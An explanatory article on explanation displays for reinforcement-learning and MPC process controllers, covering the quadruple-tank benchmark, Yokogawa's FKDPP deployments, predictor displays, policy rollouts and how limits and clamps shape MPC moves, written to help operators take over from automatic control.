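# Explanation displays for reinforcement-learning and neural process controllers

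## What is a learned controller, and what must an operator know to take over from it?

A process controller keeps part of an industrial plant, such as a boiler or a distillation column, at the conditions its owner wants. It reads sensors and adjusts valves, pumps and heaters. For most of the history of automatic control, an engineer wrote the rule that turns readings into adjustments. In a learned controller, a computer has fitted that rule, either by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical score, usually on a simulated plant) or by training a neural network on data. Operators in a control room watch the plant on screens and can usually switch a controller off and set the valves themselves. An explanation display is all or part of a screen that shows them what a controller is doing and why, so that they can tell when to leave it alone and are ready to take over when they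 have to.

### The layers of plant control

The lowest layer consists of single loops. In each loop, a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller compares one measurement with its target, the setpoint. The difference is the error, and the controller computes one output by adding terms for the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. A big plant has hundreds of these loops, which run in a distributed control system (DCS), the network of control computers and operator stations. Each loop has a small panel on the operator's screen with the measurement, the setpoint, the output and a switch between automatic and manual. An operator can see from this panel that the inlet valve is opening because the level is low, without a separate explanation.

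Model predictive control (MPC) sits above the loops and handles many variables together. Every minute or so, it uses a model of the plant to forecast the controlled variables (CVs), the temperatures, levels and purities that matter, over a window ahead. It searches for the sequence of moves in the manipulated variables (MVs), the valves and setpoints it may change, that best meets the targets without crossing a limit. Then it applies the first move and plans again. Many plants add an economic optimizer above MPC. Every hour or so, the optimizer calculates which steady operating point earns the most at current prices and passes that point down as a target. This point is usually at or very near several limits at once, because staying further away mostly means losing throughput or wasting energy. The industry calls MPC and its relatives advanced process control (APC).

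A learned controller can work at any of these levels. It can replace a loop or an MPC and move valves directly, or it can supervise the loop or MPC by choosing its setpoints. Safety interlocks, which shut equipment down at fixed trip points, normally stay separate from all these controllers.

### Four tanks and two pumps

In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on a simulated quadruple-tank process, a small benchmark. Two pumps send water to four tanks, and the two upper tanks drain into the two lower ones. The controller must hold the two lower levels, $h_1$ and $h_2$, at their setpoints. In the usual layout, each pump feeds one lower tank directly and also feeds the upper tank above the *other* lower tank, so each pump affects both lower levels.

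The vocabulary of reinforcement learning fits onto this rig easily. The state is what the controller receives: here six numbers, the four levels and the two errors between the lower levels and their setpoints. The action is what it sets, a pair of pump voltages between 0.1 and 10, renewed every 20 seconds. The reward is the score for each step:

$$r_t = -\left[100(\hat h_{1,t}-\hat s_{1,t})^2 + 100(\hat h_{2,t}-\hat s_{2,t})^2 + \lVert \hat u_t-\hat u_{t-1}\rVert^2\right]$$

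where $s$ is a setpoint, $u$ is the pair of voltages, and the hats mean that every quantity is on a normalised scale. A perfect step scores zero. The weights matter: a level error of 0.1 costs as much as a pump change of a whole unit, so the score does very little to discourage abrupt pump moves. It also has no term for a tank running over or running dry. Whatever this controller learned about limits, it did not learn it from the reward.

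The policy is the function that turns the state into the next action. The critic, or value function, estimates how much reward will follow. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, separates two versions: one scores a state, and the other scores a particular action taken in that state, with the policy in charge from then on:

$$Q(s,a)=\text{average of }\left(r_0+\gamma\,r_1+\gamma^{2}\,r_2+\cdots\right)$$

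Here $r_0$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $r_1$ is the reward one step later, and so on, and the average covers everything that might happen along the way. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Kim and colleagues set it to 0.9, so with 20-second steps a reward 200 seconds away carries about 35% of its weight, and one 800 seconds away (the interval between setpoint changes in training) carries about 1.5%. The critic's estimates, and any display built on them, therefore mostly reflect rewards expected in the next few minutes.

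Policies and critics often learn together. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes this as an actor-critic architecture, in which the policy acts and the critic scores its actions. Kim and colleagues used one such method, soft actor-critic, for a million steps. At 20 seconds a step, that would take about 231 days on a real plant, which is why this kind of training happens on simulators. Once training ends, the plant needs only the policy, but a display that draws on the critic needs the critic to be kept as well.

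In the test run, the trained controller oscillated a little at first, but after about 3,000 seconds it tracked both setpoints well. When the setpoint for $h_1$ changed at around 4,000 seconds, $h_1$ first moved in the wrong direction. Engineers call this an inverse response, and here it results from how the pumps and tanks are connected. To raise a lower level using water from the tank above, the controller may speed up one pump and slow the pump that feeds the lower tank directly, so the level dips until the water from above arrives. This looks like a mistake to someone watching the trend. But when Kim and colleagues simulated the opposite moves, the inverse response in $h_1$ shrank, the one in $h_2$ grew, and control got worse overall.

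### Why taking over is hard

Suppose the operator switches the pumps to manual at that moment. Most control systems hold the last output, so the pump output doesn't jump, but the tank levels can still change. An upper tank may be filling, and water that the controller sent up minutes ago has yet to come down. A level that is at its setpoint now can soon be well above it, even if nobody touches the controls.

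An economic optimizer makes this worse. People who run a plant by hand tend to keep a margin from its limits, and the optimizer uses up that margin. Over weeks it can move the plant to a combination of rates, temperatures and levels that no one on the shift has ever run, and that stays steady only because the controller corrects it every minute. The operator's feel for the process (this much valve for that much level) was learned under other conditions, and most processes respond differently when conditions change. The controller may also have been compensating for a fault, such as a fouled heat exchanger, that shows up only as a valve creeping towards the end of its travel. Operators usually have to take over when an instrument has failed, the feed has changed, or the controller itself is performing badly.

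So the operator needs answers to five questions, and the information available to answer them differs a lot between layers of control.

| The operator's question | PID loop | MPC | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it doing? | Measurement, setpoint, output | The same, for many variables | The same, for many variables |
| Why? | The error on one measurement | A written objective and the limits that bind | The output of a fitted function; perhaps a critic's score |
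| What comes next? | No forecast, but easy to guess | A forecast and a planned sequence of moves | No stored plan in an ordinary policy |
| How close are the limits? | Alarm settings | Limits are part of the calculation | Only if engineers put them in the state, the reward or a separate check |
| Can it still be trusted? | Experience, sensor-fault flags | Gap between forecast and measurement | Nothing, unless someone adds it |

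The right-hand column describes a bare policy, like the four-tank one. Engineers can add a forecast, a limit check or a warning to it, but the added part may be incorrect.

### What runs in real plants

The best-documented case is a butadiene distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, owned by the chemical company ENEOS Materials. The control-system maker Yokogawa supplied the controller, which uses FKDPP, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Yokogawa (2023) announced the controller's formal adoption after a field test that began with 35 consecutive days in January and February 2022 and continued for most of a year. The controller sets two valves to hold the liquid level, keep the product pure and use as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa reports that it cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control.

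According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated account with interviews from the plant, the DCS and APC had both failed to automate those two valves, and operators had been working them by hand. The plant staff say that if things go wrong they can stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation. For these valves, though, normal operation meant an experienced person making frequent corrections. Taking over therefore depends on a manual skill that operators no longer practise daily when the AI runs the valves. In the 2023 announcement, ENEOS Materials' production-technology director names the retirement of experienced personnel as one of the industry's problems.

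Operators had a chance to get used to the controller before it took over the valves, because they first typed its proposed settings into the DCS themselves. Even so, during the 35 days several of them phoned a member of the production team to ask if they could stop it, because it was doing things with the valves that they hadn't thought of. Yokogawa does not say what answer they got or what was on their screens when they called.

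Yokogawa claimed in a 2023 announcement that the same control model stayed in use after a maintenance shutdown in which the plant was modified, and offered this as evidence of robustness. But the account with the interviews reports that a new version of the model started up in April 2022, after what looks like the same shutdown. Both may be loosely worded, but an operator deciding how far to trust the controller would want to know whether it tolerated the changed plant or engineers refitted it.

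The largest deployment is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where, as Yokogawa (2025) announced, several coordinated FKDPP agents control the unit that strips acid gases out of natural gas. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to its CENTUM VP control system. In initial results, the unit used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% less electricity, and it needed far fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation is still under way. Fewer interventions reduce the operators' workload but also give them less practice, on a unit with more to control than the two valves at Yokkaichi.

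Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a press release in Japanese, announces AI functions as a standard part of the CENTUM control system from 19 November 2026. The details here come from Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote and the site published without a human reading it first, so they deserve some caution. According to the article, the learned controller runs as a block inside the ordinary field controller, and the operator follows it from the usual station, like a PID loop. R7.02 also adds a soft sensor, a program that estimates a product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows, and displays the weight of each variable in its estimate. The article mentions no such display for the controller.

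If that is right, the operator can see what the learned block is doing but little of why. A PID panel works because the person reading it already knows the rule behind it. With a two-valve policy behind the same panel, the numbers are still there, but nobody knows the rule. Yokogawa sells richer screens for the same generation of CENTUM. Control Design's *Yokogawa Advanced Operation Graphics (AOG)*, a product notice in the vendor's wording, promises earlier anomaly detection, operator guidance and "future state insights", but doesn't connect any of these to the learned controller.

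Data-centre cooling is the other case that people usually cite. Google and its laboratory DeepMind announced in 2018 that neural networks were directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres. They said that the system discarded low-confidence actions, and that the site's existing automatic rules took over when an operator left AI control. The announcement is too old to be much evidence about 2026, but it is a useful contrast with Yokkaichi, where control returns to a person.

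### Seeing into, seeing through

"Transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings in this field. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, written for the US nuclear industry, call them seeing into and seeing through. Seeing-into transparency makes the automation's goals, activities, inner workings and effects visible to the operator. Seeing-through transparency makes the automation itself unnoticeable, so that the person seems to deal directly with the task. Electronic stability control in cars is a successful example of seeing through, because it corrects skids silently and drivers don't need a display to explain what it is doing.

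The cautionary example is MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the nose down whenever a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Boeing assumed that pilots would never need to attend to it and left it out of the flight manual and the transition training. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor triggered it and the crews fought a system they could not identify. Skraaning and colleagues don't think this refutes seeing through, and they warn that showing everything can overload people. That seems correct, but seeing through is defensible only where nobody will ever have to take over. A plant whose safeguard is to "stop the AI" doesn't meet that condition, because somebody might then have to run the process.

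Engineers can make a controller understandable to an operator in two ways. They can make the policy itself readable, an approach Saulières calls intrinsic, by writing it as a set of rules, a decision tree or an equation. Or they can leave the policy opaque and compute a post-hoc explanation of it after training. A readable policy needs no separate explanation, although a long enough list of rules is no easier to follow than a neural network. A post-hoc explanation is a separate calculation and can be wrong about the controller. MPC falls between the two. Engineers can read its objective, model and limits, but few people could predict its next move from them. Learned controllers also have one readable part, the reward, because engineers write it. The four-tank reward fits on one line of a screen. It shows what training pushed the policy to maximise, but not how well the policy learned to do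 so.

Skraaning and colleagues point out that computer scientists first built post-hoc explanation methods for AI developers, who have time and can rerun things. For plant operators they propose "attainable comprehension", a level between fully understanding the system's inner workings and not understanding them at all, which gives operators the means to form a simplified rationale for what an opaque system does. This is probably the realistic aim for most learned controllers. But they define the rationale's purpose as being to "justify and build trust in" the automation's decisions, and a rationale can build trust even if it is false.

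### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

An explanation display could improve an operator's understanding, confidence, reliance or takeover performance, and a gain in one doesn't guarantee a gain in another.

Understanding means having a correct picture of how the controller behaves. One test is to freeze the screen and ask the operator what the controller will do next. Qing and colleagues cite a similar definition of explainability, as the degree to which a person can consistently predict a model's result. Confidence is how far the operator feels able to trust the controller, and a questionnaire measures it. Appropriate reliance is the behaviour of following the controller when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. An experiment can measure this only if it includes cases where the controller is wrong. If the controller is right in 95 cases out of 100, an operator who accepts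 everything makes the correct choice 95% of the time but catches none of the five errors. Takeover performance is how the plant behaves after the operator takes over, for instance how long it takes to settle, how far it strays past its limits and how much product ends up out of specification.

An operator can understand a controller perfectly and still take over too late to help, or distrust it for bad reasons and still be excellent at manual control. When Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of one military transparency model, they had to report task performance, workload, trust and situation awareness separately because the results differed across these measures.

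The Yokkaichi interviews are typical of current industry reports. Operators who were nervous at first now "feel comfortable", and a member of the team puts the controller's reliability at 100%. Both statements express confidence in the controller. Someone also says that people can pick up new know-how by watching the valves, which is a claim about understanding, but nobody seems to have tested it. The phone calls were decisions about whether to rely on the controller, and they can't be scored without knowing whether it was right on those days. Neither of Yokogawa's accounts of the column mentions an exercise in which an operator took over from the controller during a disturbance.

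## Can a display show what the controller will do next?

Engineers have used predictor displays to show human operators forecasts since the late 1950s. A computer runs a model of the plant much faster than real time, starting from the latest measurements, and plots the predicted behaviour on the operator's screen. *Advanced Display Concepts in Nuclear Control Rooms*, by Clark, Banks and colleagues, gives the example of an analogue computer that runs 500 times faster than the plant and restarts 50 times a second, so that each run covers the next ten seconds.

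The model also needs an assumption about the controls. Usually the assumption is that the operator leaves them where they are, which *A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems* (Warner, 1969) calls on-line prediction. An automatic controller, though, keeps reacting during the forecast period, so the computer needs fast copies of both the controller and the plant. Warner calls this supervisory prediction, and an operator watching a learned controller would need it.

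### What the early experiments found

Most of the early work used simulated vehicles. Warner asked people to bring a simulated object to rest at a target as quickly as possible. Their timing was consistent with a prediction on the screen, but without one it generally got worse the further ahead they had to think. *Developments in Predictive Displays for Discrete and Continuous Tasks* (Goillau, 1978) reviews many similar results, including a 1963 lunar-landing simulation. After a few tries, a typist using a predictor did better in that simulation than test pilots and astronauts without one. In some studies the unaided group eventually caught up, so part of the benefit was faster learning.

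Goillau then tested a predictor on something much closer to a process plant, a 90-gallon reactor at Warren Spring Laboratory in Britain. The vessel, pumps and control panel were real, but water replaced the chemicals, and a computer calculated the heat the reaction would have produced and heated the vessel to match. Experienced operators had to keep the temperature near 60°C while they added reactant. Goillau gave them a chart recorder with one pen for the current value and three for the values expected in 10, 20 and 30 seconds. These predictions extended the recent trend in a straight line, without using a model of the reactor.

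Four operators ran batches with and without the temperature prediction. All four did better with it, and their average profit per batch rose from £80 to £138. Another four had a prediction of acidity, which changes faster, and their rise from £70 to £78 was not statistically significant. Yet the operators said the temperature pens were "nice" but not of much practical use. Goillau suggests that they took the information in without noticing. Some of the gain may also have come from a better chart, since one operator preferred the new recorder to the panel instrument it replaced. Either way, the operators did better with a display they considered of little use, so asking operators whether a forecast helps is a poor way to find out.

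People can do worse with a bad forecast than with none. In an earlier simulation of a chemical reactor, Goillau's crude predictor amplified noise, and people made less product with it than without it. In another experiment, fifteen students kept two drifting pointers within limits. When the pointers responded slowly, a simple predictor that extended the curve of their recent movement worked about as well as an exact model, though the simple predictor required more control effort. When the pointers responded quickly, the exact model was better, but the most useful length of forecast fell from about 23 seconds to about 10 as random disturbances grew. Even an exact model cannot include a disturbance that hasn't happened yet, and the students found the far end of the forecast line misleading.

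A person was steering in all these experiments, so they are good evidence that a forecast helps someone who already has the controls, but only indirect evidence that it helps someone decide when to take them. Control rooms were slow to adopt predictor displays. Clark and colleagues report that the nuclear industry regarded them as a somewhat "sophisticated toy", partly because each plant would need its own model and nobody fully understood how all the important variables affected one another. One later example is Knudsen and Jakobsen's *Schedulater*, which plots live data from a bio-based process together with predictions from a physical model, so that an operator can see, for instance, that two filters will be off-line at the same time.

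### The forecast inside MPC

Model predictive control depends on forecasting. The prediction horizon is how far ahead the model predicts. The control horizon is how many future moves the controller may choose, perhaps a third of the number of steps in the prediction horizon, according to *Model Predictive Control*, a technical overview.

The calculation starts with a forecast of what the controlled variables would do if the controller made no further moves. They will usually keep changing, because earlier moves are still taking effect. The controller then adds the effect of possible new moves and searches for the best sequence. An operator taking over may find the first forecast more useful, because it shows roughly what will happen if they switch to manual and touch nothing.

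A model predictive controller (MPC) never carries out most of the moves it plans. *Multivariable process matrix display and methods regarding same*, a patent for an MPC display, describes a typical controller that may calculate 60 to 120 future moves for a variable but carry out only one before it plans again.

Current consoles show some of what the controller will do next. According to Emerson's *DeltaV Predict and DeltaV PredictPro* (2023), the predicted values of controlled and constraint variables appear automatically on the operator's historical trends. The planned moves are harder to find. In a thread on Emerson's user forum, *is it possible to display the control horizon in MPC operate Pro?*, someone who wanted to see a controller's plan before switching it on was told that one Emerson product shows the future moves and another shows only the predicted outcome. The person who replied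 added that the time scale may confuse people, because the moves stop well before the process settles. Another patent, *Apparatus and method for visualization of control techniques*, shows less, using a small panel that charts the last actual value, a predicted value and the final steady value against the limits.

### The plan and the path

An operator could easily read the planned moves as a promise, but the controller will revise them at the next step. Some of the revision comes from disturbances and model errors. Some of it would happen even with a perfect model and an undisturbed plant, as a small example shows. Take a process that follows

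$$y(k+1)=0.9\,y(k)+0.1\,K\,u(k)$$

where $y$ is the controlled variable, $u$ is the input, $k$ counts the steps and $K$ is the gain, the eventual change in $y$ for each unit of $u$. Let $K=1$, start at $y=0$ and set a target of 10. Suppose that a simple MPC looks five steps ahead, chooses one value of $u$ to hold for the whole window, and minimises the sum of the squared errors. It chooses $u=32.4$, and its forecast passes the target and reaches 13.3 at step 5. But it holds that input for only one step. At step 1, with $y$ at 3.2, it plans again and chooses 25.1. It continues like this, and $y$ actually reaches 8.6 at step 5 and never exceeds 10.

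The first forecast showed an overshoot that was never going to happen, and an operator who believed the forecast might have taken over to prevent the overshoot. Industrial controllers choose more moves and penalise large ones, which usually narrows the gap between the plan and the path the process takes but doesn't close it. To show the expected path instead of the current plan, a display would have to simulate the controller planning again at every future step.

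Aviation has a display that draws both. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, in *Increasing Pilot's Understanding of Future Automation State*, tested one at NASA with ten airline crews in a flight simulator. A magenta line shows the planned route. A green line shows where the aircraft will go over the next five minutes, given the autopilot's current settings and the rules by which it changes mode. If air traffic control asks the crew to slow down early in a descent, the aircraft descends less steeply while it slows, and the ordinary display makes it look certain to miss its next altitude restriction. The green line bends back and meets the restriction. Etherington and colleagues say that without the green line, pilots almost always deploy the speed brakes, which wastes fuel. The crews rated the display highly and reported no extra workload, but these results mostly measure whether crews accept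 the display, and the study had no failure scenarios designed to test the prediction itself.

### Getting a forecast from a policy

A policy network computes only its next move, with no further plan that a display could show, so engineers have to construct the forecast. The obvious method is a rollout, in which a computer gives the current state to a copy of the policy, applies the resulting move to a simulated plant, returns the new state to the policy, and repeats. For the four-tank controller with its 20-second steps, 40 repetitions cover 800 seconds. Because the policy reacts at every simulated step, the result is the path and not just a plan. A policy is easier to forecast this way than an MPC, which would have to solve an optimisation problem at each step.

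The tanks' inverse response, in which a level dips before it rises, shows what such a forecast could add. The dip comes from the balance of flows in the first lower tank:

$$A_1\frac{dh_1}{dt}=\text{direct flow from pump 1}+\text{drainage from the tank above}-\text{drainage from tank 1}$$

where $A_1$ is the tank's cross-section. The direct flow falls as soon as pump 1 slows, and the drainage from above takes time to catch up. Johansson, Horch and colleagues (1999), in *Teaching Multivariable Control Using the Quadruple-Tank Process*, show that this kind of behaviour depends on two valves. With equal pump flows, it occurs when more water goes to the upper tanks than directly to the lower ones, and good control is then much slower. Some of their students thought their controller was faulty and stopped the experiment to look for the problem, when all they were seeing was a slow response. Johansson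 and colleagues concluded that students should hear beforehand how long the response takes.

A straight-line predictor would make that mistake more likely, because during the dip it would forecast a further fall. A rollout would show the dip, the turning point and the recovery. If the level was still falling well after the forecast turning point, the operator could also tell that something was wrong with the plant, the controller or the forecast.

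A rollout needs a simulator that matches the plant, an accurate starting state (including anything no instrument measures) and assumptions about future setpoints and disturbances. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, object that small errors accumulate from step to step, and that a limited number of simulated runs covers only a fraction of what could happen. Limited coverage is a minor problem if the simulator is fast enough for thousands of runs. Accumulated error is serious, particularly if engineers forecast with the same simulator they used for training, because the display may then show the policy controlling the simulated plant well when it controls the real one poorly.

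Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, collect the forecast during training instead. Alongside the critic, their method keeps a table $H$ of how often each future state and action should occur, and updates both in the same way:

$$H(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow H(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}+\gamma H(s_{t+1},a^{*})-H(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $a^{*}$ is the next action with the highest score, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a table with a one for the current state and action and zeros elsewhere. If both tables start at zero, multiplying the expected visits by their rewards and adding the products gives exactly the critic's score.

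Yau and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover these expected states from the critic afterwards. In their example, two routes both end with a reward of 2. The critic scores either route as 2, so nobody can tell from the score which one lies ahead. Their conclusion that no post-hoc method could produce such explanations is too strong. The proof rules out working backwards from the scores, but anyone with the policy and a good simulator can still run the policy forwards in the simulator.

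The two forecasts also differ in that a rollout estimates what will happen, while $H$ records the expectations learned in training. In a blackjack experiment, an agent trained on too little data stopped drawing cards early, and its table showed an inflated expectation of going bust. That is very useful to an engineer looking for a training fault, but an operator usually wants to know what will happen. The table also adds together visits at different times, so it shows where the plant may go but not when. Dividing each of the four-tank controller's six inputs into ten ranges would give the table a million states, before counting any actions. A neural network can replace the table, but the forecast then no longer matches the critic exactly.

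Ruggeri and colleagues restore the timing. For any outcome that engineers choose, their method estimates its expected value $h$ steps ahead, if the controller takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. It does this by learning a separate discounted total, $T_h$, for each length of forecast, and then comparing neighbouring totals:

$$\text{expected outcome at step }h=\frac{T_h-T_{h-1}}{\gamma^{h}}$$

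For example, subtracting the total up to step 9 from the total up to step 10, then dividing out the discount, gives the outcome at step 10. If the outcome is an event, such as a level being above its limit, the estimate is the probability of that event at that step. Engineers can train these estimates after the policy is finished and without a model of the plant, but they need data that include moves the policy would not normally make. Few plant owners will want a controller experimenting on a live column, so the data would probably come from a simulator.

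Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a small simulated taxi that has to fetch a passenger without running out of fuel. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast shows a pickup after four or five steps and a drop-off after about ten. With 9 units, it shows the taxi refuelling first, which reveals a threshold in the policy that nobody wrote down. They call the explanations "reliable and trustworthy", and the average errors are tiny, but the largest errors are not. For moves the policy chose, the largest error in the probability of running out of fuel averaged 0.17 over ten training runs. For moves it didn't choose, the figure was 0.34, and for one harmless event it was 0.78. The errors were mostly underestimates, which is a problem for a display meant to warn of trouble. Ruggeri and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a continuous process like the tanks.

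### When the model is wrong

All of these forecasts depend on a model or on data from one, so an error in the model can make the display wrong. In the one-variable process, for example, an operator in manual might hold the input at $u=10$. The display's model has $K=1$ and forecasts a rise towards 10, below a limit of 12. The real plant has $K=1.5$, so its output rises towards 15 and crosses the limit at step 16, where the original forecast was 8.1.

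A live display would correct itself as measurements arrived, and its forecast would depend heavily on how it did so. If it restarted the model from the latest measurement each time, as the classic predictor display does, the forecast would always return to 10. At step 15, with the plant at 11.9 and still rising, the screen would show a line sloping down.

MPC usually corrects its forecast differently. *Compute and Trend a Future PV* explains that it shifts the whole forecast by the present error and leaves the shape unchanged. In the example, the forecast first shows a limit crossing when the controller recalculates at step 5, and it predicts that crossing for step 51. By step 10, it predicts the crossing for step 20. The operator gets a warning, but it overstates the time left. The forecast also omits the dynamic effect of disturbances and load changes, according to the same article.

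A shaded band shows the uncertainty in a forecast better than a single line does, provided that it is wide enough. Engineers can run the forecast many times with different plausible gains, feeds and disturbances and shade the range of results. If they allow for gains between 1 and 1.5, the top of the band crosses the limit at step 16, as the plant does. If they assume that the model is accurate to within 20%, the highest gain they try is 1.2, the band never reaches the limit of 12, and the operator sees a forecast that looks safe in every case. The only real way to check the width is to store old forecasts and count how often the plant stayed inside the band, during upsets as well as on quiet days. Ruggeri and colleagues leave error intervals for their forecasts to future work.

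A little evidence suggests that people can use a prediction given as a range. Goillau describes an experiment by Laios in which eight people scheduled steel ingots through furnaces. They did better when the display showed the interval in which each ingot might arrive than when it gave a numerical estimate. Narrowing the intervals by about 20% with better statistics made no difference.

A band can still mislead when the controller might follow either of two distinct paths. The taxi with 10 units of fuel usually drives straight to the passenger, but turns back to refuel if it meets traffic early. The average of those two journeys is a route it never takes, and a band wide enough to cover both would shade the empty space between them. A few sample paths, drawn as separate thin lines, would show both routes.

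## Can a display show which limits hold the controller where it is?

A forecast shows where a plant is heading but not why. A refinery or petrochemical plant under MPC is usually heading towards a particular set of limits. Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues explain in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* that these controllers typically work in two stages. On every cycle, the first stage solves a linear program (LP), an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the limits are straight-line functions of the variables. The solution gives each variable a target, the steady value at which it should settle. The second stage does the forecasting and move-planning described earlier, aiming for those targets.

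The LP itself is short:

$$\min_{\Delta u}\ \sum_i c_i\,\Delta u_i \quad\text{with}\quad \Delta y_j=\sum_i K_{ji}\,\Delta u_i$$

where $\Delta u_i$ is the change in MV $i$, $\Delta y_j$ is the eventual change in CV $j$, and every variable must stay between its lower and upper limits. The cost $c_i$ is negative if raising that MV earns money. The gain $K_{ji}$ is how far CV $j$ eventually moves when MV $i$ rises by one unit and the other MVs stay still. Engineers call the full table of gains the gain matrix.

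### Why the targets sit on limits

With a linear objective, each further step in a profitable direction adds the same profit, so there is no reason to stop before a limit. For two MVs, the permitted region is a polygon and the best point is a corner, where two limits cross. For $n$ MVs, a corner needs $n$ limits. If $m$ of the MVs are free, meaning between their limits, the other $n-m$ are at theirs, and the remaining $m$ limits must be CV limits. The number of free MVs therefore equals the number of CVs held at limits, apart from ties and corners where extra limits happen to cross. A CV with a fixed setpoint counts as held because its two limits coincide.

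All the other CVs float. The LP only has to keep them in range, so drift within that range is not a fault. When no point satisfies every limit, the controller keeps the MV limits, which are hard, and drops CV limits in an order that engineers have set, least important first, until a solution exists.

Here is a small case with both CVs at their upper limits:

$$y_1=2u_1+u_2\le 20,\qquad y_2=u_1+u_2\le 12$$

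Both MVs can range from 0 to 10. Each unit of $u_1$ earns 3 and each unit of $u_2$ earns 2. The most profitable corner is $u_1=8$, $u_2=4$, which earns 32.

Now the operator raises the limit on $y_2$ from 12 to 13. The controller lowers $u_1$ to 7 and raises $u_2$ to 6, even though both MVs have positive gains on $y_2$. Raising $u_1$ by 1 would have used up the new room on $y_2$ but pushed $y_1$ two units over its limit. Lowering $u_1$ by 1 and raising $u_2$ by 2 is the only combination that adds 1 to $y_2$ and leaves $y_1$ unchanged.

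Moves like this lead operators to switch controllers off. Ranjan and Kaisare's *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control* reports that operators commonly switch MPC off because its move differed from the one they would have made or because they didn't understand it.

### Partial pivoting

Engineers use a calculation called partial pivoting to work out such moves in advance. They sort the variables into those held at limits (subscript $c$) and those that are free ($f$), and split the gain matrix to match:

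$$\Delta y_c=K_{11}\Delta u_f+K_{12}\Delta u_c$$
$$\Delta y_f=K_{21}\Delta u_f+K_{22}\Delta u_c$$

Because there are as many free MVs as held CVs, $K_{11}$ is square, and it normally has an inverse. Solving the upper equation for the free MVs gives

$$\Delta u_f=K_{11}^{-1}\Delta y_c-K_{11}^{-1}K_{12}\,\Delta u_c$$

and putting that into the lower one gives

$$\Delta y_f=K_{21}K_{11}^{-1}\Delta y_c+\left(K_{22}-K_{21}K_{11}^{-1}K_{12}\right)\Delta u_c$$

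The limits are now the inputs, and the controller's response is the output. In the small case both MVs are free and both CVs are held, so only $K_{11}$ remains:

$$\begin{bmatrix}\Delta u_1\\ \Delta u_2\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix}^{-1}\begin{bmatrix}0\\1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}0\\1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}-1\\2\end{bmatrix}$$

An ordinary gain describes how the plant responds when the other MVs are held constant. The closed-loop gain in *Data Visualization for Large-Scale Model Predictive Control* (Elnawawi, 2020) holds the other CVs constant instead. A table of closed-loop gains is therefore more useful for understanding the controller, but it is valid only for the current set of active limits. In the example, it holds until $y_2$'s limit reaches 15, when $u_2$ hits its maximum of 10. Raising $y_2$'s limit beyond that changes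 nothing. A display would have to recalculate the table every time a variable reached or left a limit.

The profit rose from 32 to 33 when the limit moved by one unit. That gain per unit is the limit's Lagrange multiplier, or shadow price. It is zero for an inactive limit, so a list of multipliers shows which limits are restricting profit and by how much. The list doesn't show how close the plant is to an inactive limit, because the multiplier is zero whether the temperature is 1 degree or 50 degrees away from it.

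The required moves depend heavily on the gains. If the gain of $u_1$ on $y_2$ were 1.9 instead of 1, the two CVs would respond almost identically to the MVs, and the same one-unit change would require $-10$ on $u_1$ and $+20$ on $u_2$. With a gain of 2.1, it would require $+10$ and $-20$. An error of about 10% in this gain can therefore reverse both moves. In *Improved Gain Conditioning for Linear Model Predictive Control*, Harb, Sanborn and colleagues identify such nearly redundant gains, together with model errors, as a cause of aggressive MPC moves. A pivoted table uses the same gains as the controller, so it would explain these moves correctly even though they would be wrong for the plant.

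### Clamped variables

Operators can usually change the limits themselves. When a valve sticks or an analyser misreads, they often do what engineers call clamping, which means tightening the limits on the affected variable until the controller can barely move it. The repair may take days or weeks, and by then another shift is on duty and nobody restores the old limits.

Suppose someone has clamped $u_2$ at 4 in the small case, and the limit on $y_2$ then drops from 12 to 11. With $u_2$ free, the controller would have raised $u_1$ to 9 and cut $u_2$ to 2. With $u_2$ clamped, it has to cut $u_1$ to 7. If $u_1$ is the feed rate, a forgotten clamp makes the controller cut production when it could have raised it.

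Boder's *Switching off* describes a refinery cracker whose optimizer had been off for some time. Operators had gradually clamped most of the flows, temperatures and pressures, along with many of the constraints, until nearly all the basic controllers were constrained and the optimizer had nothing left to adjust. Boder, a consultant with 39 years in the field, calls this the most common problem he has seen with multivariable controllers. A few sites prevent it by locking the limits, but Boder notes that locking may also stop good operators from thinking actively about the constraints.

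A display can at least show a clamp by drawing the current limit inside the normal one. If it shows only that a variable is "at its limit", the operator cannot tell whether that limit is a real boundary of the equipment or a value someone entered weeks ago.

### The MPC Elucidator

The MPC Elucidator is the best-known attempt to put all this on an operator's screen. In *The MPC elucidator* (2002), Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues began with a cognitive task analysis, a study of what operators have to notice, work out and decide. They found that the existing displays, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, did not effectively support monitoring, diagnosis or control.

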